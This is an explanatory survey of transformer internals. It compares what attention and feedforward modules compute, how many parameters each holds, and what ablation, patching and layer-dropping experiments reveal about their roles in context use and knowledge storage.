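# Separating the contributions of attention and feedforward modules in transformers

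## Attention and feedforward modules, and what it means to contribute

Most large language models are transformers, which are neural networks built from a stack of similar blocks. Each block contains an attention module, which lets each position in a text take in information from other positions, and a feedforward module, which then transforms the vector at each position separately. Papers also call the feedforward module an FFN, an FFW or an MLP (multilayer perceptron). A common view is that attention handles context while feedforward modules store knowledge. Testing that view requires being clear about what the two modules compute, how large they are, and what it means for a module to contribute to a model's behaviour.

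### How a decoder transformer predicts the next token

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In a decoder transformer, the design used in GPT-style models, the prediction at each position can use only that position and earlier ones. To generate text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

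The computation starts with a lookup. Each token in the vocabulary has a learned vector of *d* numbers, its embedding, where *d* is the width of the model. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every module adds its output. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the work of one block as two additions. With $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$ as it enters the block:

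$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

$$x_i^{\text{out}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Attention takes every vector up to position $i$ as input, whereas the feedforward module takes only the vector at position $i$. Current models rescale the vector before each module. This step is called layer normalization, and the formulas here leave it out.

After the last block, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A model that gives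 the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 nats.

An attention module contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the incoming vectors by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$, a key $k_j = x_j W_K$ and a value $v_j = x_j W_V$. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets a weight, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values, passed through an output projection $W_O$:

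$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

Here $d_h$ is the width of the head, usually *d* divided by the number of heads. The module's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a head's basic action as moving information from one token's residual stream to another's. They also point out that the two halves of the formula are separable, with queries and keys determining which positions the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determining what information arrives.

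The plain feedforward module has two matrices with a nonlinear function $g$ between them:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ expands the vector, typically to a hidden width of 4*d*, and $W_{\text{out}}$ brings it back to *d*. Each of the hidden numbers after $g$ is a neuron. In older models $g$ simply sets negative numbers to zero. Newer models mostly use a gated form, in which a second projection multiplies the first one element by element:

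$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(g(x W_{\text{gate}}) \odot x W_{\text{up}}\big)\, W_{\text{down}}$$

In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared several gated forms with the plain one. The gated form has three matrices, so Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third to keep the number of parameters equal. The best gated versions still predicted missing text better, with a loss of about 1.63 against 1.68 for the plain module. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain.

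### How the parameters divide

With heads of the usual width, the query, key, value and output matrices of an attention module each hold *d*² parameters across all heads, or 4*d*² together. A plain feedforward module has two matrices of *d* by 4*d*, or 8*d*² parameters, and a gated module with Shazeer's reduced width has the same number. Feedforward modules should therefore hold about two thirds of the parameters in the blocks.

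OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta, closely matches these formulas. It has 64 blocks and a width of 9,216, so the formulas give 339.7 million attention parameters and 679.5 million feedforward parameters per block, or 21.7 billion and 43.5 billion overall. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) count 21.7 billion parameters in the model's attention heads and 43.4 billion in its feedforward modules.

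The ratio of two to one no longer holds for many newer models. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the attention module. *COMPACT* (Kwek and Yin, 2025) gives a formula by which the module's parameter count falls from 4*d*² to 2*d*²(1 + 1/*H*) when *H* query heads share each set. Some of these models also have a wider feedforward module. The per-block counts below come from *LILA* (Behera, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), a paper on shrinking models by deleting neurons.

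| Model | Attention (millions) | Feedforward (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 339.74 | 679.48 | 2.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 67.11 | 135.27 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | 41.94 | 176.16 | 4.2 |
| Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-70B | 150.99 | 704.64 | 4.7 |

Mixture-of-experts models have a much higher ratio of feedforward to attention parameters than dense transformers. They replace the single feedforward module in a block with many experts, and a small learned router selects a few of them for each token. *FlatAttention* (2026) cites DeepSeek-v3 as an example. In the larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the feedforward modules hold 114.71 billion parameters and attention holds 0.96 billion, a ratio of about 120 to one. But only four of the 128 experts in each block process a given token, so each token uses roughly 3.6 billion feedforward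 parameters, a little under four times the attention count.

The difference in size between the modules affects almost any comparison of them. Deleting the feedforward module from a block of Llama-3-8B removes four times as many parameters as deleting the attention module, so greater damage would not by itself show that the modules differ in anything but size. Parameter count does not measure importance either, because a small module can carry information that the rest of the model needs.

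### Necessity, sufficiency and direct effect

Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Saying that a certain module contributed could mean at least three things.

One question is whether the module is necessary for the behaviour. Researchers test this by ablation. They disable the module's output, for instance by setting it to zero, and check whether the model still predicts "Rome".

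Another question is whether the module is enough to produce the behaviour. In a trained model, the usual test is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a prompt that does not lead to "Rome", replaces the module's output with its output from a run that did, and checks whether the model now answers "Rome". A more demanding test is to train a model that has only one kind of module and see whether it learns the behaviour.

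The remaining reading concerns whether the module writes the answer itself or supplies something that later modules use. The residual stream makes this measurable. Every module adds its output to the stream, so the logits at the last position $n$ split into a sum with one term per module, as Ferrando and colleagues show:

$$\text{logits} = \Big(x_n^{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{blocks}} \text{Attn} + \sum_{\text{blocks}} \text{FFN}\Big) W_U$$

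A module's direct effect on the answer "Rome" is the entry for "Rome" in the module's own term. Its indirect effect is the effect it has on that answer by changing the input of later modules. For example, an attention module in the last block affects the logits directly and also indirectly, through the feedforward module that follows it.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give an invented example in which the three readings do not all lead to the same conclusion. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in its first block copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A feedforward neuron in the next block responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". No other component matters. Ablating either the head or the neuron removes the answer, so both are necessary. When the model runs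 on two random words instead, restoring the neuron's original output brings "Prize" back. Restoring only the head's output does not, because the neuron also requires the embedding of "Peace", which is still missing. Only the neuron raises the logit of "Prize" directly, so someone who measured direct effects alone would give the feedforward module all the credit, while someone who relied on ablation would divide it evenly between the two modules.

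The neuron's sufficiency is also weaker than it sounds, because its restored value comes from a run in which the head had already influenced it. The patch therefore includes the head's contribution too. This gives late modules a general advantage in such tests.

Redundancy produces the opposite pattern. If either of two heads can supply a piece of information, ablating one changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary although each is sufficient. Trained models behave partly like this, because when researchers ablate a module, later modules often change their output in ways that compensate. This is known as self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which the compensation came to about 70 percent of the lost effect. An ablation can therefore understate what a module does in normal operation.

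Joint training makes the separation even harder. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* that attention weights depend on both the query and key matrices and the residual stream that feeds them. Feedforward modules in earlier blocks add to that stream, so disabling one changes what later attention heads do, even though the heads' matrices stay the same.

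### Using the prompt and using the weights

The common claim sets context against knowledge, so a test of it needs prompts that call on one more than the other.

A demonstration is a solved example placed in the prompt before the question. Few-shot testing gives the model a few demonstrations, as in Bansal and colleagues' example "dogs → bark, lions → roar, ducks →", where the right continuation is "quack". Zero-shot testing gives none, as in "English phrase: I like dogs. German phrase:".

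In-context learning means doing a task by using information or examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. In a simple case, a model can continue "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat on the mat" by repeating the earlier text. Parametric recall means producing information that is stored in the weights and absent from the prompt, such as "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in".

Researchers use the term in-context learning in different ways. Bansal and colleagues apply it to zero-shot as well as few-shot prompts. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use it for the general tendency of models to predict better as a text goes on. They measure it as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts, so a more negative score means the model gains more from context. A module could matter a lot for this score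 and little for few-shot accuracy, or the other way round.

Few-shot and zero-shot tests can also each involve both in-context learning and recall. In the duck example, the demonstrations establish that the task is about animal sounds, but the model has to recall "quack" from its weights. A translation prompt can mix the two within one answer. If the prompt shows "I like dogs" with its translation "ich mag Hunde" and then asks for "I like ducks", the model can copy "ich mag" but must recall "Enten". Conversely, a zero-shot question may follow a paragraph that contains the answer. If an ablation lowers few-shot accuracy, the result is therefore ambiguous until we know which part of the task has failed.

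### The common claim

*Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) contains a typical version of the claim that facts and other knowledge in the weights are stored mainly in the feedforward modules, while attention mainly relates the parts of the context to one another.

The part about knowledge draws heavily on *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which treats each neuron as a memory with a key, which detects a pattern in the input, and a value, which favours certain next tokens. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, annotators found at least one recognisable pattern in the texts that most activated each of 160 sampled keys. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the actual next token in the text that most activated its key in up to 3.5 percent of cases, against 0.0004 percent by chance. In the lower layers,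 the match rate was close to zero. These results are good evidence that feedforward modules link patterns to likely continuations. But many of the patterns were turns of phrase or broad topics, such as text ending in "substitutes" or text about television shows, so the evidence falls short of showing that the modules store facts.

The part about context draws on induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues studied. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. It does this even in sequences of random tokens, where memorised word pairs don't help. Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning in models of every size. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models.

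Neither paper compared the two kinds of module on the same behaviour, so the claim that grew out of them is best treated as a hypothesis. In its simplest form, it predicts that disabling attention should harm answers that depend on the prompt and spare parametric recall, and that disabling feedforward modules should do the reverse. The Colosseum prompt is a problem for this prediction. The model predicts "Rome" at the position of the word "in", and only attention can bring information about the Colosseum there, so attention is necessary for recall even if the fact is stored in feedforward weights. Dong and colleagues therefore defend a weaker version, in which feedforward modules are responsible for memorising knowledge but work together with attention to do it.

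Researchers were still testing what attention and feedforward modules each contribute in 2026. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) compares models with and without feedforward modules, using predictions registered before the measurements. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) takes one-layer models at successive points in training, freezes their attention weights and trains only the feedforward weights further.

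## What each module can compute without the other

Proofs about simplified networks partly answer whether attention and feedforward modules can do each other's work. If attention handles context and feedforward modules store knowledge, each should do the other's work badly or not at all. Feedforward modules alone cannot use context, but attention alone can store knowledge, though it has other limits.

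### Feedforward modules work on one position at a time

If we remove the attention module from every block, no information can pass between positions. The prediction at position $i$ then depends only on token $i$ and, in some models, on the number $i$, however many blocks there are. The model gives the same prediction after "The Colosseum is in" as after any other text of the same length that ends in "in". At best, it predicts as well as a table of how often each token follows any given token.

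Even experiments on feedforward memory therefore need some attention mechanism. In *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2025) gave their feedforward-based model one attention head so that it could combine the input tokens.

### An attention head takes weighted averages

The limits of attention are harder to state, because the softmax makes the module nonlinear. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* therefore holds the attention weights fixed. Let $u_j$ be the vector at position $j$ after normalization. A head multiplies each $u_j$ by the value matrix $W_V$, sums the results using the fixed attention weights, and multiplies the sum by the output projection $W_O$. Each of these steps is linear, as is adding the outputs of several heads, so the module's update is a linear function of the normalized vectors.

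Averaging also limits what attention can compute, whatever the attention weights. Softmax weights are never negative and always sum to one, so the output projection receives a weighted average of the values $v_j = u_j W_V$. This average lies in the values' convex hull, which is the set of all their possible weighted averages. For two values, the hull is the line segment between them.

For example, suppose two tokens have value vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) and attention scores of ln 3 and 0. The exponentials of the scores are 3 and 1, so the weights are 3/4 and 1/4 and the weighted average is (1.5, 0.5). Different scores would move the result along the segment between the two value vectors. No scores could produce (2, 2) or (0, 0), because the result's coordinates always add up to 2.

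If we reverse the sign of the first token's normalised vector and keep the weights fixed, its value becomes (−2, 0) and the output becomes (−1.5, 0.5). Only the sign of the first token's contribution has changed, as linearity requires. A feedforward neuron that sets negative numbers to zero is not linear, because it turns 2 into 2 but −2 into 0.

*A Controlled Study* concludes that an attention layer selects and moves content from the context and cannot create representations that the context does not support. The proofs do not justify a conclusion this strong. The hull contains averages of the values, which have already passed through a learned matrix, and that matrix could turn the vector for "France" into one for "Paris". In a real model, the attention weights also change with the input, so the layer's behaviour can be nonlinear.

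Both the averaging and the nonlinearity disappear when the text has only one token. The softmax then has a single score to work with and always returns a weight of 1. *A Controlled Study* shows that a network of $L$ attention-only blocks reduces in this case to

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \Big(I + \frac{B_\ell}{\rho_\ell}\Big)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $B_\ell$ is a fixed matrix made from the weights of block $\ell$, and $\rho_\ell$ is the root-mean-square size of the vector entering that block. The network is a linear map apart from the $L$ numbers $\rho_\ell$. A 20-block model has 20 such numbers, whereas an ordinary feedforward module of width 512 has 2,048 neurons in every block.

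### Why pure attention collapses and real transformers mostly do not

Stacking modules that average may make the vectors at different positions more and more alike. If they become identical, the matrix with one row per position has rank one and the model can no longer distinguish the positions. This is known as rank collapse.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that it happens extremely fast in a network with no feedforward modules and no residual connections, where each attention module's output replaces the incoming vector instead of adding to it. Let $r_0$ be the distance between the input matrix and the nearest matrix with identical rows, and $r_L$ the same distance after $L$ blocks. Then

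$$r_L \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\; r_0^{\,3^L}, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d_h$ is the width of their queries and keys, and $\beta$ is a limit on the size of the weights. The bound goes to zero whenever $r_0\sqrt{c}$ is below 1. With $c = 1$ and $r_0 = 0.5$, it is 0.125 after one block, about 0.002 after two and less than 10⁻⁸ after three.

Each block cubes the distance because it multiplies three small factors. When the rows are nearly identical, every position has nearly the same query and nearly the same set of keys. The positions' attention patterns therefore differ by products of two small deviations, one in the query and one in the key. These patterns then average nearly equal values, which brings in the third small factor. More heads don't prevent the collapse, because the output is a sum over sequences of heads, one from each block, and every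 term in the sum collapses.

Residual connections let a route through the network skip any block, so the sum includes $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ routes that pass through exactly $l$ of the $L$ blocks. One route skips every block and carries the original embeddings, with their differences intact, to the end. When Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas removed the residual connections from three trained models, including BERT, a text-encoding transformer from Google, the vectors quickly became uniform even though the feedforward modules remained.

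Their proof that residual connections can prevent collapse is much weaker than the collapse theorem. It shows only that suitable weights exist at any depth, and its example is a network that leaves its input unchanged because all its value matrices are zero. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (Joseph et al., 2025) later gave a sufficient condition for scaled residual connections to prevent collapse.

The theorem accounts for feedforward modules with a factor $\lambda$, the most by which a module can stretch the distance between two inputs. The constant becomes $c\lambda$, so a large $\lambda$ loosens the upper bound. A looser bound allows slower collapse but doesn't prove that it occurs.

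Normalization can affect whether collapse occurs. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas argued that it plays no role because the rescaling could be absorbed into the value matrix, but this is wrong, since normalization scales each position's vector by its own factor, while a value matrix treats all positions alike. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) showed that the outcome depends on the weights. Without normalization or residual connections, GPT-style models also collapse, because every later position can draw on the first token and drifts towards it. With normalization, collapse still happens under mild conditions on the input if the value matrices only rotate or reflect vectors, but other value matrices avoid it.

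Their counterexample has two tokens. The first attends only to itself, and the second gives equal weight to both. The value matrix leaves the first coordinate unchanged and adds $w$ times that coordinate to the second. With $w = 2$, the first token can settle at (0, 1) and the second at about (−0.5, −0.87). There, the second token's own update includes −1 in the second coordinate, which cancels the +1 from the first token. Normalization keeps the vectors' lengths in the proportion this cancellation requires. But in simulations, Wu and colleagues found that only a fairly small range of starting vectors led to such arrangements.

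Residual connections and normalization together may only slow the collapse. In *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025) studied idealised attention in which the query, key and value matrices are all the identity. Token vectors that started perpendicular to each other still converged in direction in the limit of infinite depth. Convergence was exponential when normalization came after the addition to the stream, as in the original transformer, but only polynomial when it came before attention, as in GPT and LLaMA models. It was slower in these models because the vectors in the stream grow longer, so each new update turns them less.

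Measurements on trained models suggest that collapse is not a practical obstacle when these components are present. *A Controlled Study* found that the vectors in its 20-block attention-only model had an effective rank of at least 173 out of 512 in every layer. *Force without transmission* (2026) studied other networks, with 9 to 11 million parameters, and reports that collapse occurred when the residual connection was weakened. With the connection intact, neither a growing penalty on large weights nor larger initial weights caused collapse. The 2021 theorem is therefore a poor argument that feedforward modules are necessary, because it describes a network that is not used in practice.

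### Building a neuron from an attention head

Residual connections also allow attention to do something that looks like the feedforward module's speciality. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, proved that one head of width 1 can reproduce one feedforward neuron exactly, provided the neuron uses the SiLU function or a rescaled version of it. SiLU is a smooth relative of the function that sets negative numbers to zero:

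$$\text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The construction adds a constant "bias token" to the text and lets each position attend only to itself and that token. Let $z$ be the number the neuron would compute from the position's vector before applying SiLU.

1. The head gives the position itself a score of 0 and the bias token a score of $-z$.
2. The softmax turns these scores into the weights $\sigma(z)$ and $\sigma(-z)$.
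3. The value is $z$ at the position itself and 0 at the bias token, so the weighted average is $z\,\sigma(z)$.
4. The output projection writes this number into the stream in the direction that the neuron would have used.

For $z = 2$, the position's own weight is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. For $z = -2$, the weight falls to 0.12 and the output is −0.24. Changing the sign of the input now changes the size of the output as well as its sign, because the attention weights also change. They can change because the bias token supplies a second position, which the one-token network lacked. The output still lies between the two values, $z$ and 0, as the convex-hull argument requires.

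Converting a whole feedforward module requires one such head per neuron. Huben and Morris calculate that this would add 49,152 heads to each block of GPT-3, which normally has 96. The number of stored weights need not grow much, since each new head requires only the two vectors that already defined its neuron. But Huben and Morris expect the computation to become slower, because many small vector operations replace one large matrix multiplication and the mask discards much of the work.

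The theorem covers the plain feedforward module but not the gated form. The construction also only approximates GeLU, the activation function in GPT-2 and GPT-3, with an error of up to about 0.02 per neuron. It requires a special mask that ordinary language models don't use. Huben and Morris show how to encode the mask in the query and key weights instead, but for GPT-2 this would take weights larger than a billion, and they expect it to interfere with training. The construction proves that attention-only models can in principle compute what standard transformers compute, but it would be surprising if training ever found this particular solution.

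### How much attention can memorise

Attention can store information by imitating neurons, but this is inefficient, and more direct methods exist. In this literature, a model memorises an association if it gives the highest logit to the right next token after a particular input. A capacity bound describes how many arbitrary associations some choice of weights can memorise.

Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, proved that a single attention layer can memorise at least

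$$H\,(\min(n, d_h) - 1) + 1$$

examples, where $n$ is the length of the context. Their proof makes each head responsible for its own group of examples. It assumes that the input vectors are sufficiently independent and that the context is shorter than the width of the model, which is rarely true of current language models. Dana and colleagues removed the limit on context length and raised the bound to $Hd_h + d$. For a layer with 12 heads of width 64 and a model width of 768, the size of the smallest GPT-2, the earlier formula gives 757 examples and the later one 1,536.

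That is very little for a layer with about 2.4 million parameters, and real capacity is higher. Dana and colleagues trained one-layer models on all 2,500 pairs from a vocabulary of 50 tokens. The number of pairs memorised grew in proportion to the number of heads, as their formula predicts, but it grew roughly with the square of the head width, much faster than the formula allows for.

The proof is pessimistic because it fixes the model's whole output vector for every example, and the number of such equations that a layer can satisfy is limited by its width. Choosing the right token only requires its logit to be the highest, so some error in the vector does no harm. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, exploit this freedom. To link each input $x$ to an answer $f(x)$ in one $d \times d$ matrix, they add up one product of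 vectors per association:

$$W = \sum_x e_x^{\top}\, u_{f(x)}$$

Here $e_x$ and $u_{f(x)}$ are random row vectors of length 1 that stand for the input and the answer. Multiplying $e_x$ by $W$ gives $u_{f(x)}$ plus a small amount of every other answer vector, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The correct answer gets a logit of about 1. The interference from $N$ stored associations is roughly $\sqrt{N}/d$, so it stays small until $N$ approaches $d^2$, the number of parameters in the matrix. The capacity in the exact theorem is smaller by logarithmic factors, and the theorem assumes that every input has a different answer. A feedforward module with $m$ neurons can similarly store about $md$ associations.

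### Two places to store the same facts

Nichani and colleagues apply these memories to a simple model of factual recall. A text contains a subject such as "France" and a relation such as "capital" among irrelevant tokens, and a one-layer transformer has to produce the answer. With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, there are $SR$ facts to store. The researchers prove that either kind of module can store these facts.

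If the facts are stored in the feedforward module, attention finds the subject and the relation and adds their embeddings together at the last position. The feedforward module then maps this sum to the answer. This module needs about $SR$ parameters, again up to logarithmic factors.

The attention-only solution finds the answer that two sets have in common. One head finds "France", and its value and output matrices turn it into the sum of all answers about France, including Paris and the name of the president. Another head finds "capital" and produces the sum of all capitals. Only Paris occurs in both sums, so it receives the highest logit. Nichani and colleagues assume that no answer belongs to two relations, which this solution requires. When there are at least as many relations as possible answers per relation, it again needs roughly $SR$ attention parameters. An information-theoretic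 lower bound shows that no storage method could do much better than these two solutions.

The intersection method is consistent with the convex-hull result, because each head still outputs an average of values. The fact comes from the matrices that produced those values. So the information about France that attention must bring to the last position can arrive already converted into possible answers.

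In both solutions, attention has to separate the subject and relation from the other tokens, which sets a minimum for the total width of the heads. Nichani and colleagues trained one-layer models of many shapes and found that, above this minimum, the number of facts stored rose in proportion to the total number of parameters, as the theory predicted. With 1,024 facts, accuracy stayed near 100 percent when they shrank the feedforward module and enlarged attention, or did the reverse.

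Capacity also poorly predicts which module will learn more in practice. When Dana and colleagues compared one-layer models with equal numbers of parameters, the attention-only model memorised more pairs than the one that relied on a feedforward module. They attribute this to the feedforward module being harder to train. They still expect feedforward modules to hold most facts in large language models, which may be right, although their experiment is evidence against it.

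The theory therefore allows a model to store facts in attention's value and output matrices, in feedforward weights, or in both, and its correct answers look the same in each case. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether large models use memories of this kind and whether researchers could trace particular facts to one module or the other. Answering these questions requires experiments on trained models.

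## Removing modules and measuring overall performance

The simplest experiment on a trained model is to disable a module and measure how much performance drops. In large language models, removing attention modules usually does much less harm than removing the same number of feedforward modules. This is surprising, since only attention can move information between positions. But the result depends heavily on which modules researchers remove and how they count them.

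### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Later modules always need some input, so ablating a module means putting something else in place of its output.

Zero ablation sets a module's output to zero, so the residual stream passes that module unchanged. The method assumes that zero is a neutral value. But if a module adds nearly the same vector on every text, later modules were trained with that constant present, and zeroing the output removes the constant along with the information specific to each text.

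Mean ablation replaces a module's output with its average over many texts. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes only the part that varies. It assumes that the average is harmless, although the module may never produce it. For example, if a neuron's activation is always close to −3 or 3, and both are equally common, its average is about 0, a value that later modules have never received.

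Resample ablation replaces a module's output with its output on a different text. The module does produce this value, but not in combination with the rest of the current residual stream. The value also carries information about the wrong text. If it comes from "The Eiffel Tower is in" while the model reads "The Colosseum is in", some of the damage comes from adding misleading information rather than from removing the original output.

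Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, divide the damage from ablation into lost information and noise from unusual internal states. They disabled a random half of the neurons in Mistral-7B's attention modules, where a neuron is one of the numbers that the heads pass to the output projection. The intact model's top prediction was the correct next token 60 percent of the time. This fell to 50 percent with mean ablation, 48 percent with zero ablation and between 18 and 27 percent with resampling. Each method removes the same information, so the differences come from the replacement values. The resampled values came from random or machine-generated text, a harsher test than using values from a closely matched prompt.

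Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all three methods on one scale. They use pairs of statements, one true and one false, that otherwise have the same wording. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on the statement being tested and $a'$ on its partner, then replacing it with the value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

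The dose is 1 when the neuron keeps its own value, −1 when it takes the partner's value, and 0 halfway between them, where it no longer distinguishes the statements. If the activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, zero-ablating the neuron on the true statement gives a dose of −4. This inserts a signal for "false" four times as strong as the false statement would produce, rather than removing the signal for "true".

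### Why the effects of removal do not add up

Interactions between modules cause another difficulty. Suppose a model scores 4 on some test with both kinds of module, 1 without attention, 2 without feedforward modules and 0 without either. Removing attention lowers the score by 3 points and removing feedforward modules lowers it by 2. These drops add up to 5 points, but removing both kinds of module lowers the score by only 4.

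The discrepancy arises because the modules achieve more together than separately. Attention alone scores 2 and feedforward modules alone score 1, which leaves 1 point that requires both. This is the interaction:

$$4 - 1 - 2 + 0 = 1$$

Either removal destroys the shared point, so adding the two effects counts it twice.

One solution is to average each module type's effect over the two possible orders of removal. Removing attention first lowers the score by 3 points, and then removing the feedforward modules lowers it by 1 more. In the opposite order, removing the feedforward modules lowers it by 2, and then removing attention lowers it by another 2. The averages are 2.5 for attention and 1.5 for the feedforward modules, which add up to the total drop of 4. This average, called the Shapley value, splits the interaction equally. The equal split is a convention, because the four scores give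 no reason to assign more of the shared point to either module type.

When modules are redundant, the interaction is negative. If removing either module alone lowered the score from 4 to 3, but removing both lowered it to 0, the interaction would be −2. A model with 40 blocks has 80 modules and 80! possible orders of removal, so researchers working with large models test only a few selected sets of modules.

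### Removing whole modules from large models

Researchers became interested in removing modules mainly because they wanted to make models smaller and faster. *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) chose blocks to remove by comparing each block's input and output vectors. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that deleting any single block except the first barely affected a model's predictions.

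Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, tested the two kinds of module separately by skipping one kind at a time in the last third of Llama-2-13B's blocks. The model's average score over four benchmarks fell from 58.5 to 56.8 without those attention modules, and to 48.2 without those feedforward modules. The abstract in the workshop listing gives the loss from removing attention as 0.9 percent, but the full paper gives 1.8 percent, and its table shows a loss of about 1.7 points. The paper's text also gives a loss of 13.1 percent for feedforward modules, but that number matches the table's result for removing whole blocks. The table's loss for feedforward modules alone is 10.3 points.

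The most detailed comparison comes from He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, which appeared in a journal two years later as *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (2026). They gave each module an importance score based on the cosine similarity between the residual stream before the module, $X$, and after it, $Y$:

$$S = 1 - \cos(X, Y), \qquad Y = X + \text{module}(X)$$

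If a module adds a vector perpendicular to the stream and a tenth as long, the cosine is 0.995 and the score is 0.005. If the perpendicular vector is as long as the stream, the score is 0.29. He and colleagues computed the scores on 256 passages of ordinary web text and removed the lowest-scoring modules all at once, without retraining. $Y$ had to include the residual stream. When they compared a module's input with only its output, and removed the four lowest-scoring attention modules, the average on four benchmarks was 39.4, compared with 65.0 for the standard score.

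The table gives averages over eight multiple-choice or yes-or-no benchmarks.

| Model | Intact | Without 8 attention modules | Without 8 feedforward modules | Without 8 whole blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 68.2 | 68.1 | 61.9 | 60.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.3 | 69.8 | 53.4 | 58.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 73.9 | 73.7 | 72.5 | 67.7 |

Guessing would score about 37.5 on this average, so removing eight feedforward modules eliminated roughly half of Mistral-7B's advantage over guessing. Removing eight whole blocks did less harm. Either the score used to select modules led to a worse set of feedforward modules being removed, or attention modules do harm when the feedforward modules that normally follow them are missing. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which quotes the journal version, gives results for the two smaller models that match these to within a tenth of a point.

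Larger models tolerated the loss of more attention modules. Llama-3-70B averaged 75.1 on four benchmarks, and still averaged 73.3 after losing 40 of its 80 attention modules. But performance can fall sharply once too many are removed. Llama-3-8B's average fell only from 67.6 to 65.8 after it lost 12 of its 32 attention modules, but it dropped to 55.4 after the model lost 16 and to 38.6, not far above guessing, after it lost 20.

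He and colleagues used no demonstrations for BoolQ, RTE, OpenBookQA and PIQA, five for MMLU and WinoGrande, ten for HellaSwag and 25 for ARC-Challenge. The average therefore mixes zero-shot and few-shot results, and separating their effects would require testing the same task with different numbers of demonstrations.

The individual scores also fit poorly with the idea that feedforward modules are mainly a store of knowledge. Removing 16 feedforward modules from Llama-2-70B slightly raised its score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, from 68.5 to 69.1. Its score on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage in the prompt, fell from 83.8 to 53.6. Tyukin and colleagues likewise found that Llama-2-13B lost 2.0 points on MMLU without its late feedforward modules, but 4.1 without its late attention modules.

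These scores do not rule out knowledge storage in feedforward modules, because most of the removed modules were in late blocks and the knowledge could be in earlier ones. The benchmarks also differ in form. MMLU requires the model to predict only the letter of the right answer, which it may still be able to do after damage that ruins other kinds of prediction. MMLU's five demonstrations may also have helped.

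### Why attention modules might be easier to remove

He and colleagues propose three reasons why attention modules change the residual stream so little. Attention patterns are sparse, so each position draws on only a few others. The vectors at different positions are often similar, so averaging them gives much the same result whatever the weights. Finally, attention outputs are small compared with the vectors the model adds them to.

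*When Attention Collapses* adds evidence that many deep attention modules do little to distinguish positions. In many pretrained models, the matrix of attention weights in these modules is close to rank one, so nearly all positions use the same weights and receive almost the same vector from the module.

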